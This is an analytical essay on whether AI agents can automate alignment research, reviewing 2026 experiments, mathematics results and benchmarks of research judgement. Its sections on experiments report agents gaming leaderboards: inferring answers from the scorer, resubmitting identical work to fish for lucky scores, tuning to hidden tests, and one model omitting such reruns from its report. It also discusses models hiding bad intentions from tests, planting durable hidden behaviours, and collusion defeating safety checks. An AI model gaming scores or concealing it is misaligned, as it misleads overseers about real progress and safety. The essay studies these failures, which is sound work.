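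Other researchers reply that starting many different programmes is itself progress. Most will probably fail, but nobody knows which until someone tries them. Even the failures help, because a newcomer can read about them in a few weeks and avoid repeating them. Jacob Hilton, another alignment researcher, adds that promising directions tend to attract people over time, so if someone has worked on an approach for years and persuaded nobody to join, it may not be very productive. Hilton also thinks better coordination could reduce some of the separation between researchers, since not everyone needs to invent a strategy from scratch.

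The field's incentives may explain part of the pattern. Academics have to build on earlier work to get published, whereas much alignment research appears on internet forums, where a new framework is more fun to write and wins more approval than a careful extension of someone else's. To that extent, alignment researchers' contributions fail to accumulate because of how the field works rather than because of the problem itself.

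Soares's argument gives limited support to the view that alignment depends on rare insight. It is about people who are already exceptional, so the constraint it describes would also apply to AI systems as good as the best researchers. It is mainly an argument for faster systems. An approach that needs 30 years of one person's thought would take one year for an equally able system that thinks 30 times faster, provided that it did not have to wait for experiments.

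Copies of an AI system may also combine their efforts better than people do. If researchers fail to combine theirs because they have different intuitions, a thousand copies that share one intuition should find it easier to develop an approach together. But copies also tend to make the same errors and look in the same places, which makes them poor at finding new approaches. A developer could therefore use several different models to find approaches and many copies of one model to develop each. New models can also learn a field's latest ideas within months, so a generation of AI researchers could be much shorter than a human one. However, they would learn the field's mistakes too, and a median-level system might not correct them.

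### When median researchers choose the ideas

A brilliant idea helps a field only if other people take it up. In *The median researcher problem* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that roughly median researchers, rather than the best ones, mostly decide which ideas spread. If most people in a field understand statistics badly, badly analysed results will spread even though a few experts can see the errors. Wentworth concludes that a small community of unusually able people can outperform a whole field, because the community's median member is better at choosing ideas.

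His evidence is that the fields whose results often fail to replicate tend to attract students with lower average IQ scores. As several commenters say, this is weak evidence. Psychology and nutrition also study complicated things with noisy data, and the public badly wants answers from them, so they might have the same trouble even with abler students. Researchers may also go along with bad methods knowingly. One commenter recalls a researcher who knew that most work in the field was shaky but saw no way to build a career except by joining in. By the late 1950s someone had warned in print that journals were failing to publish negative results, but psychologists carried on as before for about half a century. A few people who see a problem are evidently not enough to change a field, but that could be because the others don't understand the problem or because acting on it would hurt their careers.

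Influence within a field is also unequal, since laboratory leaders decide what their staff work on and a few people train many of the next generation. Where results are easy to see, median researchers copy the best ones. A median engineer can imitate a rival's aircraft without understanding why it flies better. Wentworth's problem is therefore most serious where researchers have to judge work by argument, as in conceptual alignment research. Yudkowsky similarly says that the AI safety field cannot recognise real progress, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

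If median-level AI systems joined the field in large numbers, the typical researcher would soon be an AI system. If a developer added 60,000 automated researchers to a field of 600 people, people would make up about 1% of the field. If all the automated researchers were copies of one model, ideas that the model rated highly would be everywhere, and ideas that it underrated would have very few supporters. Human researchers, by contrast, disagree with one another, so a good idea that most of them reject can survive in one laboratory until the evidence improves.

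But the developer of an AI system decides what its copies read and work on, and could tell all 60,000 to follow the judgement of the five best people in the field. The copies have no careers to protect, so they have less reason than people to go along with methods they know to be bad. Psychologists took decades to begin changing their statistical habits, whereas a developer could correct a bad habit in every copy with one change to the model or its instructions.

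Someone has to notice the bad habit first, and before handover the best human researchers can do this if they can keep up with the volume of work. After handover, a field made up of copies of one median-level model would have the worst form of the problem Wentworth describes, because no copy would be better than the median. A developer might avoid this by using a few stronger, more expensive systems to choose among the ideas and cheaper ones to do the rest.

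### Strong links and weak links

Yudkowsky and Wentworth are both mainly concerned with good ideas that a field never has or fails to adopt. In a strong-link problem, the result depends on the best contribution, and bad ones hardly matter. Music is an example, because people can listen to the songs they like and ignore the rest. Other work is a weak-link problem, where the result depends on the worst contribution. In food safety, for example, one contaminated ingredient can poison a meal however good the others are.

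When more researchers make more attempts, the best attempt tends to get better and the worst one worse. This helps a developer who needs only one good method and can recognise it, because rejecting the other 9,999 of 10,000 attempts only takes time. But if the developer has to rely on all 10,000 pieces of work, the worst one could be disastrous.

Consistency matters more than brilliance in weak-link work, because a brilliant idea at one step doesn't make up for a mistake at another. Suppose an argument that a system is safe has 50 independent steps and fails if any of them is wrong. Researchers who get each step right 99% of the time produce a sound argument only 61% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy at each step, this rises to 95%.

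Alignment researchers may not have time to wait for bad theories to die out. People often treat science as a strong-link problem, in which progress depends on the best work, because good theories survive in the long run and bad ones mostly disappear. Bad research can still do harm in the meantime. A fraudulent 1998 paper that linked a vaccine to autism persuaded many parents not to vaccinate their children, and doctors who prescribe a drug need the ordinary studies of it to be sound. In alignment, a false result that a developer uses to justify releasing a dangerous system could do far more damage.

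### Which parts of alignment are which

The search for a new alignment method looks like a strong-link problem. If one researcher finds a way to give a system the goals its developers intend, it doesn't matter how many others failed. Stealth aircraft are an example of how much a single idea can help. One participant in *PSA* estimates that radar-absorbing materials reduced an aircraft's radar signature about tenfold, while shapes worked out from theory reduced it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, though another participant questions the source of the figures.

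Success on a strong-link problem depends on the best result, which need not come from the best researchers. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both call the search for an alignment method a strong-link problem and still disagree about whether median-level systems would be enough, because they disagree about whether ordinary attempts have any real chance of finding one.

Much of the work around a new idea depends more on reliability than on insight. Someone has to write the training code correctly, watch what deployed systems do and repeat the tests on every new model. A median-level system that almost never makes mistakes would do this better than a brilliant one that is sometimes careless. Developers should therefore not assume that a system able to discover a method is reliable enough to apply it.

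Certifying a system as safe is the hardest case to classify. It resembles a weak-link problem in that one overlooked flaw can undo everything else, but finding each flaw is a strong-link problem because only one reviewer has to notice it. If 1,000 reviewers each have an independent 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw, the chance that they all miss it is about one in 23,000, and on average about ten will report it. If each reviewer also raises one false alarm, someone must pick out those ten reports from a thousand mistaken ones.

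This is a good argument for using many median-level reviewers, but it fails for any flaw that none of them could recognise. Yudkowsky would expect the fatal flaws to be like this, since he thinks very few people notice such problems unaided. Certification would then need rare insight as much as discovery does, because reviewers would have to find even the least obvious mistake in a safety argument before anyone could rely on it.

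The system under test may also be working against the reviewers. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with cars, which engineers can crash-test and redesign. A car does not try to pass the test, but an AI system might behave well only because it has learned to hide what it would do otherwise. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says that Anthropic's own tests relied heavily on its models being unable to cover up bad intentions, and that the company's published reports gave less and less assurance as the models improved. A system that looks for gaps will find the weakest check, so careful but unimaginative reviewers may catch accidental failures but miss deception.

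Developers hope to reduce this danger by using several safety methods at once, so that each catches what the others miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail, and argues that the value of combining them depends on how much their failures overlap. For example, several techniques might all fail if AI systems collude with each other, or if judging a piece of work is no easier than producing it.

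How much the checks' failures overlap matters a lot. Suppose each of three checks misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But if one dangerous system in 20 can evade every check of this kind, the chance that all three miss is about one in 20, and adding a hundred more such checks would not bring it below that. A new kind of check would help much more, but inventing one is again a strong-link problem.

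Researchers also disagree about how much of alignment depends on inventing something new. A participant in *PSA* estimates that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, most of it incremental. Many of them hope to align systems slightly more capable than people, then use those systems to help align the next ones. This participant thinks better measurement and scientific understanding could plausibly be most of what is needed, which would leave median-level systems plenty to do. Others in the discussion doubt that a method's success on today's models is much evidence that it would work on superintelligence. If they are right, median-level systems could do the incremental work perfectly without making progress on the main problem.

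The value of median-level systems would then depend on how much they can do before a sharp gain in capability makes older methods unreliable. Given several years, they could run a vast number of experiments and rule out many bad approaches, which would give a person or a more capable AI system much better evidence for finding the missing idea. If they had only a few months, the idea would probably have to come from people already in the field.

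## What automated researchers have achieved so far

During 2026, several groups gave AI agents real research problems and compared the results with human work. The agents did well when a program could score each attempt, including on some alignment problems. They did much worse when they had to judge the quality of their own research. The human comparison ranged from two researchers who tuned old methods for a week to all the mathematicians who had tried and failed to solve a famous problem.

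### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak AI model teach a strong one. Ideally the strong model ends up much better than its teacher, even though many of the teacher's answers are wrong.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this in April 2026. The agents had to train a model to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using only the guesses of a model about an eighth of its size. Their score was the performance gap recovered:

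(strong model's accuracy with the weak teacher − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it were trained on correct answers. A training method that gets the strong model to 65% recovers a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

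The human score is a modest target because the two people were tuning known methods and had much less time than the agents. If each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. The experiment shows that a lot of cheap automated search can beat a week of ordinary human work on a well-defined problem. We can't tell from it what the field's best few researchers would have achieved, or how the same two people would have done with seven times as long.

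Each agent started with a different hint, such as to use tools for examining a model's inner workings or to give some training examples more weight than others. Without the hints, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still scored almost three times as high as the people, but well below 0.97. The copies' tendency to have the same ideas therefore lowered their scores, but a few vague hints prevented much of that loss. More detailed help made the results worse. In earlier trials, agents did badly when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or started from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

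Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. The agents succeeded with several approaches that the human researchers had expected to fail. Testing every idea makes sense when experts can't predict what will work and each training run takes less than two hours. It would be impractical if each experiment took three months, and it wouldn't help with questions that experiments can't settle.

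The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding version, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. They disqualified the cheating entries they found, but new tricks appeared after they blocked the old ones.

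The agents' best method carried over to other tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. The method had previously scored 0.78, but here it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that their quick adaptation of the method was at fault, and one failed trial is not much evidence either way. But the agents had spent five days finding whatever worked on two small models and one kind of data, so much of what they found may well work only there.

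### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A second experiment covered a wider range of alignment problems and involved more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and helping with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on ways to train it out of a small model.

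Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and they combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on even one test. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, and the agents could not have the small model copy a better-behaved one.

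For comparison, 28 people proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours. All had written a paper on one of the behaviours and had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then tested.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea improved every test without harming the model's general abilities. The agents' methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

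The people never saw how their ideas performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour and could learn from every result. Seeing results matters because a good training method often fails at first for a small reason, such as a badly chosen learning rate, and works once somebody fixes the problem.

Even without any learning, the agents' larger number of attempts would nearly guarantee them a win on any one behaviour. Suppose their ideas were exactly as good, on average, as the human ones. With about four human ideas and 150 automated ones per behaviour, each of the 154 is equally likely to be the best, so the agents would win 97% of the time (150/154). They would win on all seven behaviours about 83% of the time. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison is not direct, and that picking the highest of 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is.

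The agents were cheaper than the researchers, though the experiment can't show that they had better ideas. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost around $130, excluding the computing for training, while a researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200. A developer who wants a fix for a measurable problem would reasonably choose the agents, whatever the quality of their average idea.

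The human group was probably closer to the middle of the field than the top. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at leading AI companies may have more resources, time and incentive to develop strong ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas give agents a better starting point. In 30 new runs, the agents began with one of the human proposals, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. They conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these.

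The agents in both groups had plenty of another kind of human guidance, though, because they all started by reading a survey of published research. In one trial on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a single trial could be misleading. One more idea from an experienced researcher may make little difference to a system that has already read hundreds. These runs did not test whether an unpublished insight from one of the field's best researchers would help.

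Variety in the agents' methods mattered less here than in the weak-to-strong experiment. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers, and the agents still kept improving their results. This is probably because earlier researchers had found good approaches to these behaviours. It does little harm for all the copies to choose the same approach when the literature contains a good one, but when it doesn't, someone has to look elsewhere.

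Chen and colleagues came closest to a comparison with top-level work in their final test, where Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic's staff had trained for release. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it was trying to do well on this audit, while Anthropic's staff had to prepare a product for general use.

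### Rediscovering a published method

The agents did much worse when compared with people who had made a real discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. The comparison was a technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

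Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After accounting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Epoch AI compared two models' efforts with a training method that had been successful enough to become the subject of a notable paper. This selection favoured the human side, because researchers around the world try a great many training methods and few work that well. A median researcher with the same budget might well have found nothing either. The result shows that the models fell well short of a good human discovery, but it doesn't show that they were below the median researcher.

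In follow-up tests, newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still could not match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results, even though people had already shown that the method worked. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short. So coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Researchers also have to work out whether a bad result comes from a flawed idea or a flawed experiment.

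### Two questions without a score

Unlike Epoch AI's models, the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had no number to improve. The researchers took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use per question and further money for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' paper as if for the conference.

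On a scale of 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing almost impossible to understand.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken machines without help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues asked beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck. The agents' first hypotheses also closely resembled the original authors' hypotheses.

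The two agents failed to interpret their results correctly. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test went badly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other looked for a few kinds of warning signal inside a model, didn't find them, and concluded that the model contained no useful signal. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

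Better criticism alone would not have fixed the projects. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the one built into the agents' own system rejected every draft. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

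The standard was a good conference submission that able people had worked on for months. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But a paper that narrowly misses acceptance usually gets more than a 1 or a 2, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the low scores.

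The median researcher at a good laboratory knows that one small failed experiment doesn't refute an idea, and would probably have run a larger one. The agents didn't need a rare insight to do the same, so on this part of research they seem to have been below the median, though they worked much faster than any person. Extra copies would help only if some were more persistent, and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that even a different company's model may give up in the same way.

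### When agents chase the score

A score can keep agents working when they would otherwise stop, but they may then work only on raising the score. An alignment team at Arcadia Impact ran groups of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time, with a leaderboard that ranked every submission.

In one run, the agents had to gather evidence for an essay arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed Claude's opinions. An AI judge scored each draft. After about 150 submissions, the essay had hardly changed. The agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied at random, so they kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score by chance. When the researchers told them to do real research, they kept trying to raise the score. A second run with a different model went similarly. One agent in that run restarted with no memory of the contest and collected useful data, but it went back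 to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

In another run, agents were teaching a model some invented concepts. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge was pleased. The team discovered problems only by questioning individual agents partway through. One was tuning its work directly to the hidden test, and another had submitted more than ten near-copies because it thought the scores were mostly noise.

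In the best run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. They reached the top score almost at once, so the score could no longer measure progress. They then made up harder tests, used them to improve their methods and found a way to make the behaviour last. They did this again when the team repeated the run. This suggests that agents can set themselves sensible goals, at least on a task where the next step is fairly obvious. The team had no human results to compare with any of these runs.

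Resubmitting the same work can raise its score because the leaderboard keeps the highest result. Suppose a method's measured score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 20 identical runs will score 1.9 points above the method's mean, and the best of 1,000 will score 3.2 points above it. A developer who adds more agents may therefore see scores rise steadily even though the methods aren't improving.

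In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also reran nearly identical training to get lucky results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its report. Chen and colleagues watched carefully for cheating and caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Of these, 26 were reruns, and only one of the 39 got into the top three for its problem, so the cheating had little effect.

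Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents, if anything, gave up attractive claims too easily, and they reported the disappointing results that remained. The agents had to meet a conference's reviewing standards but had no leaderboard, which may be why they were more honest and less persistent.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems have gone furthest beyond human researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new results on ten problems, most of which had long been open. An early version of the model later released as GPT-6 Astra found the solutions, using about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices for an existing model.

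A much larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the collection in *On mass-produced math*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results to be at the level of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Ninety of the problems were on a list of the 500 leading open problems, although AI systems had drawn up the list.

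One result was a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Since the 1960s, computers have used algorithms whose running time grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the length of the signal. The new algorithm's running time grows very slightly more slowly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it in practice. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, and thinks mathematicians who understood them could do many new things with them.

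It is hard to say what human level this corresponds to. No mathematician had solved any of the problems the model solved, but that means less for an obscure question that three people once spent a month on than for a famous one that the best people in the field had worked on for decades. Anyone who had solved even one of the three most important problems would rank among the best mathematicians alive, so at proving a given statement, the model was at least top-level by the standards of the whole profession.

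This is strong evidence that AI systems can produce rare insights as well as do routine research. If Aaronson is right about the new ideas, the model had hundreds of them, including some that every expert who looked had missed.

However, OpenAI gave the model problems that mathematicians had already judged worthwhile and stated exactly. Choosing and stating a problem can take as much insight as solving it. Alignment has a few problems that are already this well defined, and a system this good at proofs could help greatly with them. But in MIRI's problem of describing an agent that lets people shut it down, much of the difficulty was in finding the right conditions, and a proof would help only after someone had written those down.

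We also can't infer much from these results about the agents that failed at open-ended research. Those agents ran on other models, some several months older, and nobody has given OpenAI's unreleased model the questions that Kirgis and colleagues used. It might do much better on them. But a model that can solve famous problems might still abandon a good experiment too early, because proof attempts and messy experiments fail in different ways.

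### What proof checking adds

Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language called Lean so that a computer can check every step. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the October results.

A large number of attempts is much more useful when Lean can check the proofs without an expert. If the model had instead produced a plausible argument for each of the 4,000 problems, and an expert needed a week to check each one, the checking would have taken about 77 years of work. Lean's checks are also unaffected by fatigue or a laboratory's reputation.

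Formal proof also catches errors that people miss. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the October release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error, and the other two depended on its construction. A complete formal proof cannot contain such an error, because the computer would reject the step. Leech and colleagues count another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics.

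Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. A person can usually check this for a theorem by reading the statement carefully, since it is far shorter than the proof. For alignment, this check could be the hardest part, because a developer might have a correct proof that a system satisfies some condition and still be wrong that the condition makes the system safe.

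Proof checking also doesn't explain where the ideas came from. For the ten results in August, the model wrote the Lean versions only after it had found the arguments and people had used it to prepare the manuscripts. Lean therefore confirmed these arguments but did not guide the search for them. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof, so the model must have been fairly good at telling sound arguments from bad ones without Lean.

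Checkable answers may have helped more during training. If a developer has a model attempt millions of problems and rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check, the model gets better at finding solutions, so an enormous number of mediocre attempts can produce a more capable model. Alignment researchers can use this method only for problems whose solutions they can check.

### Many attempts or higher ability

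A correct proof could come from a model's first attempt or follow thousands of failures. The model behind the October release may therefore be an exceptional mathematician, or an ordinary one that made a very large number of attempts.

Several facts suggest that exceptional ability produced these results. OpenAI told reporters that most of them came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000, which is too little to have run the groups of 10,000 agents that had produced some earlier results. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception. A computer can sometimes find an exception by trying one case after another, but a general proof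 needs an argument that covers every case.

But a model can make many attempts in response to one prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that the model wrote between 1 million and 20 million tokens, or fragments of words, for each result. The higher figure is about as much text as 150 long novels, enough to include hundreds of failed approaches before one that works. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems, so outsiders can't tell how much the other results depended on insight and how much on search.

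Trying many problems also helps. A mathematician who works on ten famous problems in a lifetime and solves one has done very well. The model tried 4,000 problems, so even a low success rate produced hundreds of results. If each failure cost as much as each success, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is still very cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

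The success rate of 9.3% could mean that each problem had a 9.3% chance of success, in which case ten runs at every problem would have succeeded on about 62% of them. It could also mean that the model always succeeds on 9.3% of the problems and never on the rest, so more runs would add nothing. A developer choosing between more copies and a better model would need to know which is true, and only repeated runs on the same problems could show that.

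The best available comparison is between older and newer models. GPT-5 failed 1,000 times in a row on FrontierMath problems with known answers. About a year after its release, a newer model was solving problems that no mathematician had solved, mostly from a single prompt. The two sets of problems differ, so this is not a clean test. But it suggests that mathematicians who needed those results in 2025 would have gained little by running GPT-5 a thousand times more and a lot by waiting for a better model.

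## Whether good alignment research can be recognised

Most alignment research has no automatic check like the one Lean provides for mathematical proofs. Someone has to decide which proposals are worth testing and then interpret the results. If nobody can do this reliably, a developer who runs more median-level systems mostly gets more work without knowing which of it is good.

### How often researchers agree

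The most direct evidence comes from TASTE, a benchmark that Baig and colleagues built from AI safety proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, for about six minutes on average. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, for about four minutes per proposal, and revised their scores.

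Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, they agreed with people outside their own pair 49% of the time. Agreement was higher only when a researcher reported strong confidence, at 59% before discussion and 68% after. Only about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence, and the 68% is based on just 58 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

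Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 of the recorded disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal or both had found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A short conversation can resolve these disagreements. People can argue for years about what to expect, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which caused another 23%, and about how much weight to give importance, novelty and practicality, which caused 21%.

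For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements made after discussion, where the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores matched the chosen answers 77% of the time, though the figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% with a different choice of pairs. These pairs were unusually clear cases, so a researcher choosing between two ordinary proposals would probably agree with colleagues much less often.

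The 19 AI models scored between 41% and 60%. Fable 5 scored highest, followed by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 59%. Only Fable 5's score was too high to be easily explained by chance. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, higher than the much more capable Opus 5, which scored 51%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may be smaller than it looks. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though they were instructed not to. This mattered most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. A developer could probably train a model out of this habit. Also, 40 of the 92 pairs include at least one of the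 same four proposals. Without those pairs, the researchers' figure falls to about 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%. The researchers who set the answers had also discussed them with a colleague, which the models could not do.

### Agreement and success

Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so TASTE measures whether a model agrees with researchers, not whether it can tell which projects would succeed. Even perfect agreement among the ten researchers wouldn't show that they were right, because they could all have liked the same kind of bad idea. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the answers, so a model's score depends a good deal on how well it predicts that person's opinions.

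But low agreement doesn't prove that the judges are useless. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of nine such researchers would be right about 78% of the time. If the researchers share prejudices, they could be right less often, and adding more of them would help less.

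Baig and colleagues also ran a small trial with higher stakes. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals, their favourites out of 40, in a real selection round for Anthropic's research fellowship, against proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and the selectors did not notice that an AI system had written them. An AI-written proposal could therefore compete with work by full-time researchers. But the team had chosen the last-placed proposal as one of the best two of 40, so picking the best of many AI proposals is hard even for people who know the field.

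Some researchers have used citations instead of opinions. One test ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, according to how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking from a summary of each paper's main idea. Gemini did better when it could read the papers' introductions and methods, scoring 0.525, where a perfect ranking would score 1. However, introductions often discuss the results, which may have helped it.

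Citation speed has one advantage over TASTE because it depends on what happened after a paper appeared. It is still a poor measure of good alignment research, since a convenient training trick can be cited widely within months while a correct warning about a safety method may get few citations. The test also had no human scores for comparison, and developers have since released much stronger models.

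Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* tested research judgement on decisions whose consequences were already known. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

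Anthropic warns that this isn't a fair contest, because it chose moments when the researcher could have done better. Suppose two researchers are equally good, and the quality of each one's next step varies at random. The second will do better 75% of the time when the first's step is in the worse half of their own range, and 25% of the time when it is in the better half. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won about 20% of the time. Both results are slightly below what an equally good colleague would achieve in this example, though that colleague's real win rate would depend on how strictly Anthropic chose the moments.

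The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models were tested on the same 129 moments. But nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess what would have happened. The decisions were also fairly small, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing. A model could become very good at these decisions and still be poor at choosing which project to start.

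### Misleading safety assessments without deception

Poor judgement could do more harm than wasting experiments. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that poor judgement could lead a developer to release a dangerous system by mistake, even if none of the AI systems doing its research is trying to deceive anyone.

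In one plan, each generation of AI systems would do the research needed to make the next one safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't put the system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the new system, both individually and together.

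Bowkis and colleagues think that both judgements are difficult, and that people make systematic errors in them and have no clear standard for noticing those errors. If a developer trains AI systems on human approval, the systems will learn to produce work that people approve of, including work with errors that people tend to miss.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI systems to be harder to catch. Training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming, a mistake a human researcher is unlikely to make. Reviewers would also have far more work to check, and might eventually face arguments that no person can follow.

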